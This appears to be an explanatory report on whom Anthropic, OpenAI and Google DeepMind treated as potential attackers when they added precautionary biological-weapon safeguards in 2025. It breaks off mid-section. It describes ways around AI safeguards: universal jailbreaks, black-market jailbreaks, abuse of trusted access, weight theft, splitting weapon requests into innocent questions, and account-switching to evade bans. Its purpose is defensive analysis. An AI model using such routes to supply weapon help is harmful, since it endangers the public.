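# Threat actors named in the 2025 precautionary biological-risk decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

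## What did the three companies decide in 2025, and why does it matter whom they named?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released four AI models with extra safeguards against their use in making biological weapons: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5. No company claimed to have shown that its model had reached the danger level the company had defined in advance. They acted because they could not rule that out, or because they judged the model close to that level, and all three called the step precautionary.

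Each company's decision depended on its assumptions about potential attackers. Security specialists use the term "threat actor" for a person, group or state that might deliberately cause the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent. A threat model is a company's account of who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help. The three companies made different assumptions about attackers, and these differences affect which attackers their safeguards address.

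### How a threshold triggers safeguards

All three companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and commits to stronger safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of 15 April 2025, includes biological and chemical capabilities as one of three tracked categories. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic took some credit for this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

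Each framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's relevant threshold in 2025 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections instead of the ASL-2 protections on all earlier Claude models. OpenAI's threshold was "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's was CBRN Uplift Level 1, one of its "critical capability levels". The company also set a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach that level.

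The tests are seldom conclusive. Evaluators cannot ask a volunteer to build a weapon, so they rely on proxies: virology questions, exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures, and long sessions in which experts probe the model. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its main report on the Opus 4 decision, that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that its testers missed.

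Anthropic said in its announcement that the stronger protections apply when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The company must therefore use the stronger protections while it is still unsure.

### Why a biological threshold needs a person

The thresholds concern uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model. Uplift can only be measured for a specified kind of person. A clear explanation of a laboratory method might save an undergraduate several weeks, but a virologist already knows the method, and someone without a laboratory, materials or time cannot act on it. Saying only that a model "could help someone" make a weapon does not distinguish it from a university textbook.

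Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) backgrounds, OpenAI's to "novices", and Google DeepMind's to a "low-resourced actor". Such descriptions involve skill, money and time, but to different degrees.

The companies largely agree that an attacker would need a model's help over a long period. Anthropic's expert advisers told it that AI models would contribute mostly to long processes that require repeated interactions. OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model for weeks or months, and Google DeepMind expected many interactions over an extended period. An attacker who needs a long series of answers needs a dependable way of getting them, so Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that defeat a model's safeguards across most questions in a domain. Anthropic said it was not trying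 to stop the model from giving out single, commonly available facts.

A company must also choose a baseline, meaning the tools it assumes the attacker already has. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, in the wording reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Google DeepMind compares using the model with using no generative AI, and Anthropic said its deployment measures target help beyond what is possible without large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Because these baselines exclude the help that rival chatbots already offer, a new model can cross the risk threshold even if it is no better than its competitors.

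### Misusers and weight thieves

An attacker can gain a model's abilities through misuse or theft. A misuser asks the released model for help, using the same product as any other customer. A weight thief breaks into the company's systems, copies the weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) and runs the model elsewhere.

A company can counter misuse by training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers with classifiers, looking for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts. Nearly all of these safeguards run on the company's servers, so they don't constrain someone who steals the weights. Anthropic therefore divided ASL-3 into deployment measures against misuse and security controls against theft. The more than 100 security controls included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and a requirement that a second person approve access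 to the weights.

Misusing a model and stealing its weights also require different skills. Anthropic's misuser has some scientific training and needs a way past the classifiers, while its weight thief might be a criminal hacker or a corporate spy with no interest in biology. This difference is easy to miss in Anthropic's own summary, which described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers" for both deployment and security. The phrase fits the thieves but fits awkwardly with the biological threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training.

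A single plot can still involve both theft and misuse. Anthropic says it guards the weights because a thief would gain the persistent, unfettered access on which its misuse scenarios depend. OpenAI's framework likewise calls for both misuse safeguards and security controls at High capability, as *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, another LessWrong post, noted.

### The four decisions

**Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025.** Anthropic released Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. It said that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but did not say that the model had reached CBRN-3. It said that it was still evaluating the model and might return to ASL-2 if the results allowed. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, the next level up.

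Anthropic began preparing before it had those results. It had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but had noticed improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work. It then decided to apply the stronger protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they became obligatory, and it wanted practice in running them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Its companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic reported that it did not approach the threshold.

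It is unclear whether Anthropic had a choice, although its announcement presented ASL-3 as a voluntary step. Its policy allows a higher standard than the company is sure a model needs, but requires that standard when the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A company that cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 seems to be in the second case. Either way, Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later described the decision in terms of the attacker, saying it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds. At launch, the new classifiers screened only for biological weapons, not the other three kinds the threshold covers.

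On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined multi-step web research with the ability to operate a browser and run code. OpenAI decided to "treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for the High threshold without asserting that the model had met it.

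OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch, explains the reasoning. Earlier models were already close to the High threshold, the new one was somewhat better, and several gains that each look minor can together take a model past it. This reasoning addresses a real problem, because a company that checks only whether the latest gain is large could pass its own threshold without noticing. But it doesn't establish where the threshold lies. OpenAI might have applied the same reasoning one release earlier or later, so the date of the first High label is poor evidence of when a novice could first have gotten meaningful help, if one could.

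The label nevertheless changed OpenAI's argument for safety. The LessWrong writer observed that OpenAI was relying on safeguards for the first time, whereas before it could point to a lack of dangerous ability. The category also covers chemistry, but OpenAI prioritized biological tests and used them as the indicator for both because it considered biological threats potentially more severe.

**Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge, in certain CBRN scenarios and stages, to have reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. The company did not designate the model as having reached the critical capability level itself, but said that it could not rule this out and that the question needed further study. It launched the model with additional safeguards after an internal council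 had reviewed the safety case, the written argument that those safeguards were adequate.

In the same model card, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but concluded that neither the alert nor the underlying results put the model at the critical level. Deep Think also met the CBRN alert threshold, but the company did not say whether it had reached the critical level. The decision did not require stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Google DeepMind had already aligned its security with SL2, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and its framework sets no higher level for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

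In the *GPT-5 System Card* of 7 August 2025, OpenAI again chose to treat a model as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. The decision named gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model within the GPT-5 system. OpenAI still called this a precautionary approach, but its main reason had changed. Three weeks earlier it had argued from accumulated gains, whereas it now wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it was applying the label primarily to prepare the organisation for future, possibly more capable updates.

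That reason has more to do with OpenAI's readiness than with the model, and outside evidence fits it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar in capability to o3, an OpenAI model that had launched without the High label. The GPT-5 decision is therefore not a second, independent sign of danger after the July decision.

### What the press reported

Several news accounts turned these hedged positions into findings. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that the High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is the definition of the threshold, but OpenAI had said it could not show that the model met it. Nolan reported this caveat further down, along with remarks by Boaz Barak of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real" but said the company could not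 be sure the model would enable a novice. The two remarks are compatible, since a risk can justify precautions before anyone has demonstrated the harm. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) used more careful wording in its text ("could potentially") than in its headline. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Risky Business*, correctly described the decision as a High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk".

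Deep Think was reported less accurately. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* said the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", and then that it "may have reached" the alert threshold for CBRN. Both statements are wrong. Google DeepMind was definite that the model had reached the alert threshold, but undecided about whether it had reached the critical level.

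### The position since then

Anthropic still puts extra biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, its most capable model for general use, according to its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September. It has also assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of that model, against a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and judged the threshold not met, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic had rewritten its novel-weapons threshold and loosened biology safeguards on one public model during the year. The 2025 statements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply to particular models and do not settle the status of their current models.

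## Whom did Anthropic expect to misuse Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4 to be misused by someone with some technical education but no expertise in biological weapons. This person would need the model's help for weeks or months and would most likely get it with a jailbreak found online. Anthropic described this attacker in two reports published in May 2025. One was its main report on the decision, and the other was the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the internal document in which Anthropic argued that its measures against misuse were sufficient. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models, so readers have to infer this profile from the wording of the threshold, the assumptions about how an attacker would work, and a list of seven ways to get the model's help.

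### Education and skill

A model reaches CBRN-3 if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. In its main report, Anthropic gave undergraduate STEM degrees as an example of a basic background. The example comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which refers to "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)".

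This test is loose enough to include both a software engineer and a recent microbiology graduate, although only the microbiologist has been trained to work in a biology laboratory. Because the degree is only an example, a capable technician without one might also count. Anthropic did not say how much money the attacker has, or whether they start with a laboratory, materials or accomplices.

Anthropic came closest to describing a specific person when it chose volunteers to test one jailbreak, all of them novices with STEM backgrounds and no biology experience. That group is narrower than the one the threshold covers because it excludes microbiology graduates, who would presumably need less help from the model.

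Anthropic's terms for these actors also vary. The threshold covers "individuals or groups", but Anthropic wrote about AI helping "individuals" when explaining how it would meet its deployment standard, and about "non-experts" when estimating how much guidance an attacker would need. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) referred to both terrorist groups' quick adoption of new technologies and "inexperienced actors".

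These labels describe different people. A physicist with a doctorate and someone who left school at sixteen are both non-experts in biology, but the physicist has more than a basic background and the other has less. A group can divide the work, and one member may be a specialist. Anthropic did not say whether a group with a single trained virologist would still fall under CBRN-3. Its reasoning about guidance makes most sense for one person, or a few people, who are learning as they go.

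The launch classifiers screened only for biological weapons. A chemistry graduate who wanted a chemical weapon fit the threshold exactly but faced only the older protections, chiefly the model's training to refuse. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the classifiers to some other kinds of weapon. It later said it had started with biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target and because advances in biotechnology may have lowered some of the practical barriers that used to hold attackers back.

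### Kaplan's "novice terrorist"

On the day of the launch, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the specific risk was "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", so that this person could make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Time).

McVeigh killed 168 people when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He was an army veteran without a university degree, so he is a poor match for the undergraduate in Anthropic's policy. Kaplan's comparison describes motive better. McVeigh was willing to kill a great many people, and the weapon he could build limited how many he killed.

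Kaplan argued for caution because a biological attack could kill so many people. He told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. If one successful attack could be that bad, a company has reason to act even when it thinks very few people would try. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how many people like McVeigh there are, and Anthropic didn't give one. It listed the number of potential attackers among the uncertainties it would keep under review.

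Kaplan also said in the interview that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every such misuse. It wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" ones. The CBRN-3 threshold has no such limit. As written, it also covers attackers who would settle for a smaller biological attack, though they were not the people Anthropic mainly designed the new safeguards to stop.

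Kaplan's examples of the danger were something like COVID and "a more dangerous version of the flu". A pathogen made more dangerous than its natural form is closer to what Anthropic later called a novel weapon, which it came to associate with attackers who had more resources than a lone novice. In May 2025, the company had not yet made that distinction as clearly in public.

### A project that needs steady help

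Anthropic based its account of the attacker's behavior on advice from the consultancy Deloitte, from SecureBio, and from a workshop that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held for a wider group of experts. It concluded that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often involves bottlenecks.

Anthropic inferred that the most serious attacks would take weeks to months, and that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance" during that time, involving dozens of queries. A textbook or a single good answer would not be enough, because someone whose work keeps failing has to find out why, try again, and come back with new questions.

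Much of the safeguards' design follows from this view of the likely attacker. Anthropic concentrated on making universal jailbreaks rare, especially "highly effective" ones, which barely reduce the quality of the model's answers. A slow attacker is also easier to notice. According to Perrigo, the classifiers look for long chains of specific questions that a weapon-builder might ask, and Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak the model.

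Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need steady help from the model. A non-expert might instead get a very useful plan quickly and then spend months carrying it out without further help. Anthropic wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this was. It "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis because it believed that an attacker with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a shorter exchange.

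Long conversations are plausibly more useful than short ones, but short ones could still be useful enough to matter. To dismiss the risk from short ones, Anthropic would have needed evidence that a novice who gets a good plan usually fails without further help, and its public reports contain no such evidence.

Anthropic's second assumption, which has received less attention, was that the attacker wants the kind of weapon its classifiers were built to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against other approaches. Citing its experts, it believed that the two assumptions together were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk".

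Anthropic could leave out the less likely cases because of how it read its own policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. The policy's ASL-3 deployment standard requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most salient and likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It conceded that someone could read the standard more strictly, as a duty to guard against every path or to stop every attempt, but rejected that reading because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits.

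This reading is reasonable for a product with many legitimate users, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement of which attackers are likely. That judgement rests on expert opinion, and if the opinion is wrong, the safeguards could target the wrong attackers. Anthropic said that no solid real-world statistics exist to quantify the risk.

### Seven ways to get the model's help

Anthropic listed seven "threat variants", which differ mainly in how the attacker gets around the safeguards. It called one the most likely and did not rank the other six.

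1. The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet. Anthropic considered this the most salient and likely variant.
2. The attacker discovers such a jailbreak and keeps it private. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it well before the many people who hunt for jailbreaks and then report or publish them.
3. The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on a black market. The seller would have to deal only with buyers who keep it from Anthropic, the attacker would have to be among them, and the purchase would add a risk of detection. Anthropic thought this combination unlikely.
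4. The attacker abuses an exemption for trusted users, whose access the classifiers do not restrict. They might pass Anthropic's vetting or steal a trusted customer's access key. Anthropic judged this "overall unlikely" because of its vetting and monitoring.
5. The attacker steals the model's weights and runs a private copy. Anthropic believed that its security would make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers.
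6. Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unprotected version widely available, and the attacker uses that. Anthropic thought this unlikely, since the thief would also have to release the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.
7. The attacker does none of these things and asks about seemingly harmless topics that together inform the work. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

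The public jailbreak requires the least of the attacker. When Anthropic first committed to the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks, and in May 2025 many still worked on most AI models without classifiers of this kind. A graduate with no hacking skill, no criminal contacts and little money could copy one from a website. Most of the other variants require more than the threshold describes, such as a talent for jailbreaking, a seller, a stolen key or the ability to break into a well-defended company.

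Anthropic had some evidence that few people are good at jailbreaking. It had invited the public to try to get past an earlier version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

The small number of successes is more reassuring than the hours involved. Fifty hours is not much for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, so the main obstacle is skill. The participants also had a grading system that showed whether each answer was good enough, which a lone attacker would lack. A novice may be unable to tell when a jailbroken model's detailed answer is wrong.

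However, the challenge tested a different system from the one that protected Opus 4. Its questions were about chemistry, while the released classifiers covered biology. The released classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had adjusted them to block fewer legitimate requests, which it said might make them less robust. But in Anthropic's automated tests on a collection of earlier jailbreak attempts, the version prepared for release scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.

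Anthropic also tried to outbid the black market by offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A participant had found one by the launch, according to Perrigo, and Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. A bounty can persuade someone who wants money or recognition to report a jailbreak, but not an attacker who wants to use it. To stop that attacker, Anthropic depends on someone else finding and reporting the same weakness first.

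Through trusted access, Anthropic grants exemptions to customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct. People who do that work probably know more biology than the undergraduate described in the threshold, so an attacker who passes the vetting may be a trained scientist with a real job. An attacker could also steal a customer's key without having that training. Anthropic treated both attackers as the same variant, although a background check helps only against the one who applies for access.

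The two variants that involve stolen weights differ in a similar way. In one, the attacker must also be a capable hacker or have one on the team. In the other, the thief and the attacker may never meet, and once an unprotected copy is circulating, a novice can use it as easily as a public jailbreak. Securing the weights against hackers therefore also protects against attackers who couldn't steal them themselves.

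Anthropic's case against the harmless-looking questions is the weakest of the seven, because it relies on what the classifiers were meant to do. The test results are hard to interpret. The classifiers blocked everything from an internal trial on planning an attack, 72.3% of a specialist virology test and 64.6% of a set of proxy questions for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected to block all of the last two, which were designed to leave out the most hazardous material. A better argument, which Anthropic did not make, is that a person has to know which questions matter to divide a weapons project into innocent ones, and someone with only a basic background may not. If so, this approach is more worrying with a skilled attacker than with the one described in CBRN-3.

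### What "1 day out of 5–10" means over eight weeks

Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would still be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". A worked example shows how much the usefulness of that estimate depends on the attacker's need for steady help.

A 56-day project falls within Anthropic's range of weeks to months. An attacker who could use the model between one day in ten and one day in five would have access on about 6 to 11 of those days and would be shut out on the other 45 to 50.

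In the first case, the attacker needs continuing advice. They have 24 questions, the low end of "dozens", and each arises only after they have acted on the previous answer. If they can settle one question on each open day, they will need 24 open days, which take 120 to 240 days to accumulate at Anthropic's rate. The project therefore takes four to eight months instead of eight weeks. Meanwhile, the attacker may give up, make mistakes that nobody corrects, or draw attention by trying jailbreaks that no longer work.

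A jailbroken model's answers might also be poor. In an Anthropic trial, novices using a model with one known jailbreak produced plans no better than those of novices who had only the internet. Each group had just eight people, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak damages a model's answers this much.

The days when an attacker had a working jailbreak would probably be clustered. A public jailbreak works from the day it appears until Anthropic fixes it, and the company expected that it could often do so within 1 to 10 days. The attacker might therefore have about a week to ask dozens of questions, then weeks without a working jailbreak. That would help with planning but be of little use for a problem that came up in the second month.

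If one long session is enough, the attacker needs only one of the 6 to 11 open days and can choose when to begin. A safeguard that fails one day in ten stops most people on most days, but an attacker who keeps checking would wait at most nine days if the open days were evenly spaced, a trivial delay in a project of several months.

A session of that length is plausible. Anthropic's own planning trial gave novices up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan, and they could have done that work within a single run of open days. The company responded to this worry in general terms, saying that its classifiers were also meant to block short requests and that most jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse. But it acknowledged that "it is harder to be assured of our risk reduction in this case".

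The record since then has been better than the estimate. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, that it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since the classifiers launched in May 2025. If so, an attacker who relied on public jailbreaks would have had no open days, which reduces the risk in both versions of the example.

Anthropic's contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums either, but the company could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right forums. It also reported that jailbreaks found through its bounty program and by outside testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. If one of those had become public, it might have stayed usable for longer than Anthropic expected in 2025.

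### How Anthropic described the attacker in 2026

The *Risk Report* divided the biological and chemical threat into two categories. One covers novel weapons and stronger attackers. The other, which Anthropic calls "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", succeeds CBRN-3 and covers individuals or small groups with limited resources. This profile is more specific than the May 2025 wording, which described the attackers' education but did not mention money.

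Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from this analysis. It reasoned that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more, while radiological and nuclear work depends on materials that are hard to get. It was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. In its formal risk assessment, Anthropic gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, a preference Kaplan had already expressed to Time. It argued that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect them.

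Anthropic had become less specific about motive. Kaplan spoke of a terrorist, whereas the *Risk Report* describes people who attempt mass murder for various reasons, some of which are never known. After nine months of further work, the company was still uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skill levels, and it listed this uncertainty among the reasons it could not say how much its models would help in practice.

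Anthropic kept its assumption about steady help. It now expected the key biological work to take "on the order of months", with dozens of queries over weeks or longer. It repeated its doubt about the single session in nearly the same words, and again said that it had no confident view.

Anthropic changed some of its judgements about the attacker's routes, and its list of them grew to eight variants, one of them redacted. It had thought an attacker was unlikely to find a private jailbreak alone, but now called this "plausible", though it added that even extensive testing had found only a limited number. It had rated the abuse of trusted access "overall unlikely" and now rated it "unlikely, though not implausible".

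The change on trusted access makes sense, because far more people could now have it. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also offered its models without the classifiers on secure US government networks to people with Secret or Top Secret clearance. In November 2025 it had limited large organizations' exemptions to named employees who needed them, instead of covering everyone, but it expected to grant more exemptions over time. If public jailbreaks stay as rare as they have been, dishonest or careless trusted users will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

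Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, the slower review of past conversations, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had presented this monitoring as a possible way to catch jailbreaks in use. An attacker who needs the model for months leaves a long record of conversations, but this helps detect the attack only if someone reviews it.

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its threshold, as quoted in the *Risk Report*, kept the phrase "basic technical backgrounds" and the undergraduate example. It covers only chemical and biological weapons and adds that they must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which excludes the lesser attacks covered by the wording of the 2025 threshold. A developer whose model reaches this level should be able to argue that the model will not make individual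 users and "relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, most recently on 26 May 2026. Its published summaries of those revisions mention a new threshold for novel weapons but no change to the one for known weapons.

The system cards from summer 2026 describe threat actors more briefly. For Claude Sonnet 5, in June, Anthropic assessed the uplift to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". This defines attackers by the ability they lack rather than by their education, so it could include both someone with no scientific education and a trained biologist who has never worked on weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability, a label that relates to making non-novel weapons.

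Anthropic still considers undergraduates potential misusers. In its September review, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. In May 2025 the company had said only that it could not rule this out for Opus 4. Treating a model as capable is a decision about safeguards rather than a finding, and as recently as February Anthropic wrote that it was highly uncertain whether its ASL-3 models met the threshold.

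## Whom did OpenAI name for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5?

OpenAI named two threat actors for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both of whom want a biological weapon of a kind that already exists. One is a novice with some technical background, and the other is an expert. Only help to the novice counts towards the High threshold, but OpenAI wrote that it had also put safeguards in place against the expert before launching ChatGPT agent.

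Both people are harder to picture than Kaplan's "novice terrorist". OpenAI drew up profiles of threat actors but kept them internal, so outsiders must rely on its definitions and its assumptions about how an attacker would behave.

### The novice in the April 2025 framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Assistance is counterfactual if the person could not have got it without the model, and OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021.

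OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a basic, relevant background, so it excludes people who have never studied science, even though they are novices in the ordinary sense. A microbiology student clearly qualifies, but a software engineer may not, because the background has to bear on the work. Anthropic gave an undergraduate STEM degree as an example, but OpenAI gave no similar example that would settle the matter. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework does not go into the details of the capability tests, so readers cannot use them to work out how much knowledge counts as basic.

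OpenAI almost certainly did not mean the definition to include experts, because its next threshold, Critical, deals separately with help to them. Read literally, though, the definition includes a professor of virology, who also has a basic background.

The definition leaves out motive, but the framework says that biological or chemical "terror events by non-state actors" would become more likely and more frequent at this threshold. That wording excludes governments but covers both lone attackers and large organisations. OpenAI did not say how much money the attacker has or whether they have a laboratory. The framework's appendix on malicious users gives the example of terrorists who consult a model to debug the development of a biological weapon. Much like the attacker in Anthropic's account, those terrorists have already started work and run into trouble.

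OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also tracks a danger only if the outcome is new, which can mean that this kind of attacker could not have caused it before. A weapon that governments built decades ago can therefore count as a new danger once a novice could build it, which is why the threshold covers novices making known weapons.

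### What OpenAI told the public in June

OpenAI also named novices in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, a month before it launched ChatGPT agent. In a footnote quoted by the technology site BGR, OpenAI restated the High threshold as meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training".

Training differs slightly from a technical background. A physics graduate, for example, has a technical background but may never have worked with living cells. The footnote also omits the word "known" and the comparison with 2021. OpenAI presented the footnote as a summary of the framework and did not announce a change, so the April wording should take precedence where the two differ.

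OpenAI described the actors even more loosely in the body of the post. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, it warned that abilities useful for research might help "people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats" or "assist highly skilled actors". Minimal expertise is a lower standard than basic training. The High threshold does not include highly skilled actors, yet a month later OpenAI included experts in its threat model.

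Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. He was less worried about entirely new threats than about people replicating things that experts already know well. Axios described novices as people without a background in biology.

That explanation leaves out the microbiology student, whom the framework's definition includes, but it fits the people OpenAI later recruited to play the novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a trial in two waves. The first used experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with no background in biosafety. For the second, a vendor supplied contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology. Anthropic had chosen similar volunteers for its jailbreak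 trial. Both companies tested people near the weaker end of their own definitions, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might do better than those participants.

### From actor profiles to critical steps

The ChatGPT agent card describes how OpenAI built its threat model, but not in enough detail to reproduce it. The description summarises an internal Safeguards Report and omits information that might help attackers. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, then refined the threat model with help from a wider group of reviewers, including people from SecureBio.

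OpenAI began with scenarios that each combined a type of attacker, defined by motives, resources and abilities, with a biological agent, a route to a weapon and an estimate of the impact. It concentrated on scenarios that were plausible given current biology and AI, in which AI played a central part and the harm was large enough to matter. It also preferred scenarios from which it could draw broader lessons.

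OpenAI then laid out a "weaponization lifecycle", the phases through which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and outside experts checked it. For each phase, OpenAI collected the methods an attacker might use, dozens in all, and looked for the points where the attacker would turn to an AI model to supply knowledge, help solve a practical problem or carry out a task itself.

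Some of these points matter more than others. OpenAI calls a step "critical" if it meets three conditions:

- The attacker cannot do without it, so that someone who fails there slows down significantly or gives up.
- It is common to several types of threat actor.
- AI would play a central part in completing it.

A step that only a government laboratory would take fails the second condition, however dangerous it is. Finding a private place to work might be essential for every attacker, but it fails the third condition because a chatbot is little help with it. OpenAI also defined "semi-critical" steps, which are common and which AI helps with, but which some attackers could skip.

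Finally, OpenAI looked for weaknesses in its own systems that an attacker might exploit at these steps, and chose countermeasures. An attacker might, for example, spread activity over several accounts, take over somebody else's account or return after a ban. The attacker OpenAI had in mind is therefore persistent and somewhat deceptive, but need not be a skilled hacker.

Concentrating on steps that many attackers share is efficient because a safeguard there can hinder all of them, but someone who takes an unusual route gets less attention. OpenAI limited this problem by making its basic rules broader than its list of critical steps. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications.

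### Nation states, terrorists and lone wolves

In the second condition for a critical step, OpenAI gave "nation states, terrorist organizations, and/or lone-wolf scenarios" as examples of threat actor types. In the card, OpenAI uses these examples to help decide which steps are common enough to deserve priority, not to list the adversaries that the safeguards can stop.

If terrorist groups and lone attackers have to solve a problem that governments have also had to solve, the government examples are evidence that the problem is hard to avoid. But they don't suggest that blocking a chatbot's answer would stop a government, which could put its own scientists on the problem. The "and/or" suggests that a step could qualify even without an example from a state.

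OpenAI did not certify its safeguards against nation states, and the harm it associates with the High threshold involves only non-state actors. But it did not expressly exclude states from its claims about users. A government scientist with a ChatGPT account is a user and could be the expert in OpenAI's threat model, because OpenAI's description of that expert does not specify an employer. The safeguards therefore apply to such a scientist in principle, though they would probably matter less to someone with a well-equipped laboratory and expert colleagues.

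### Why OpenAI added experts

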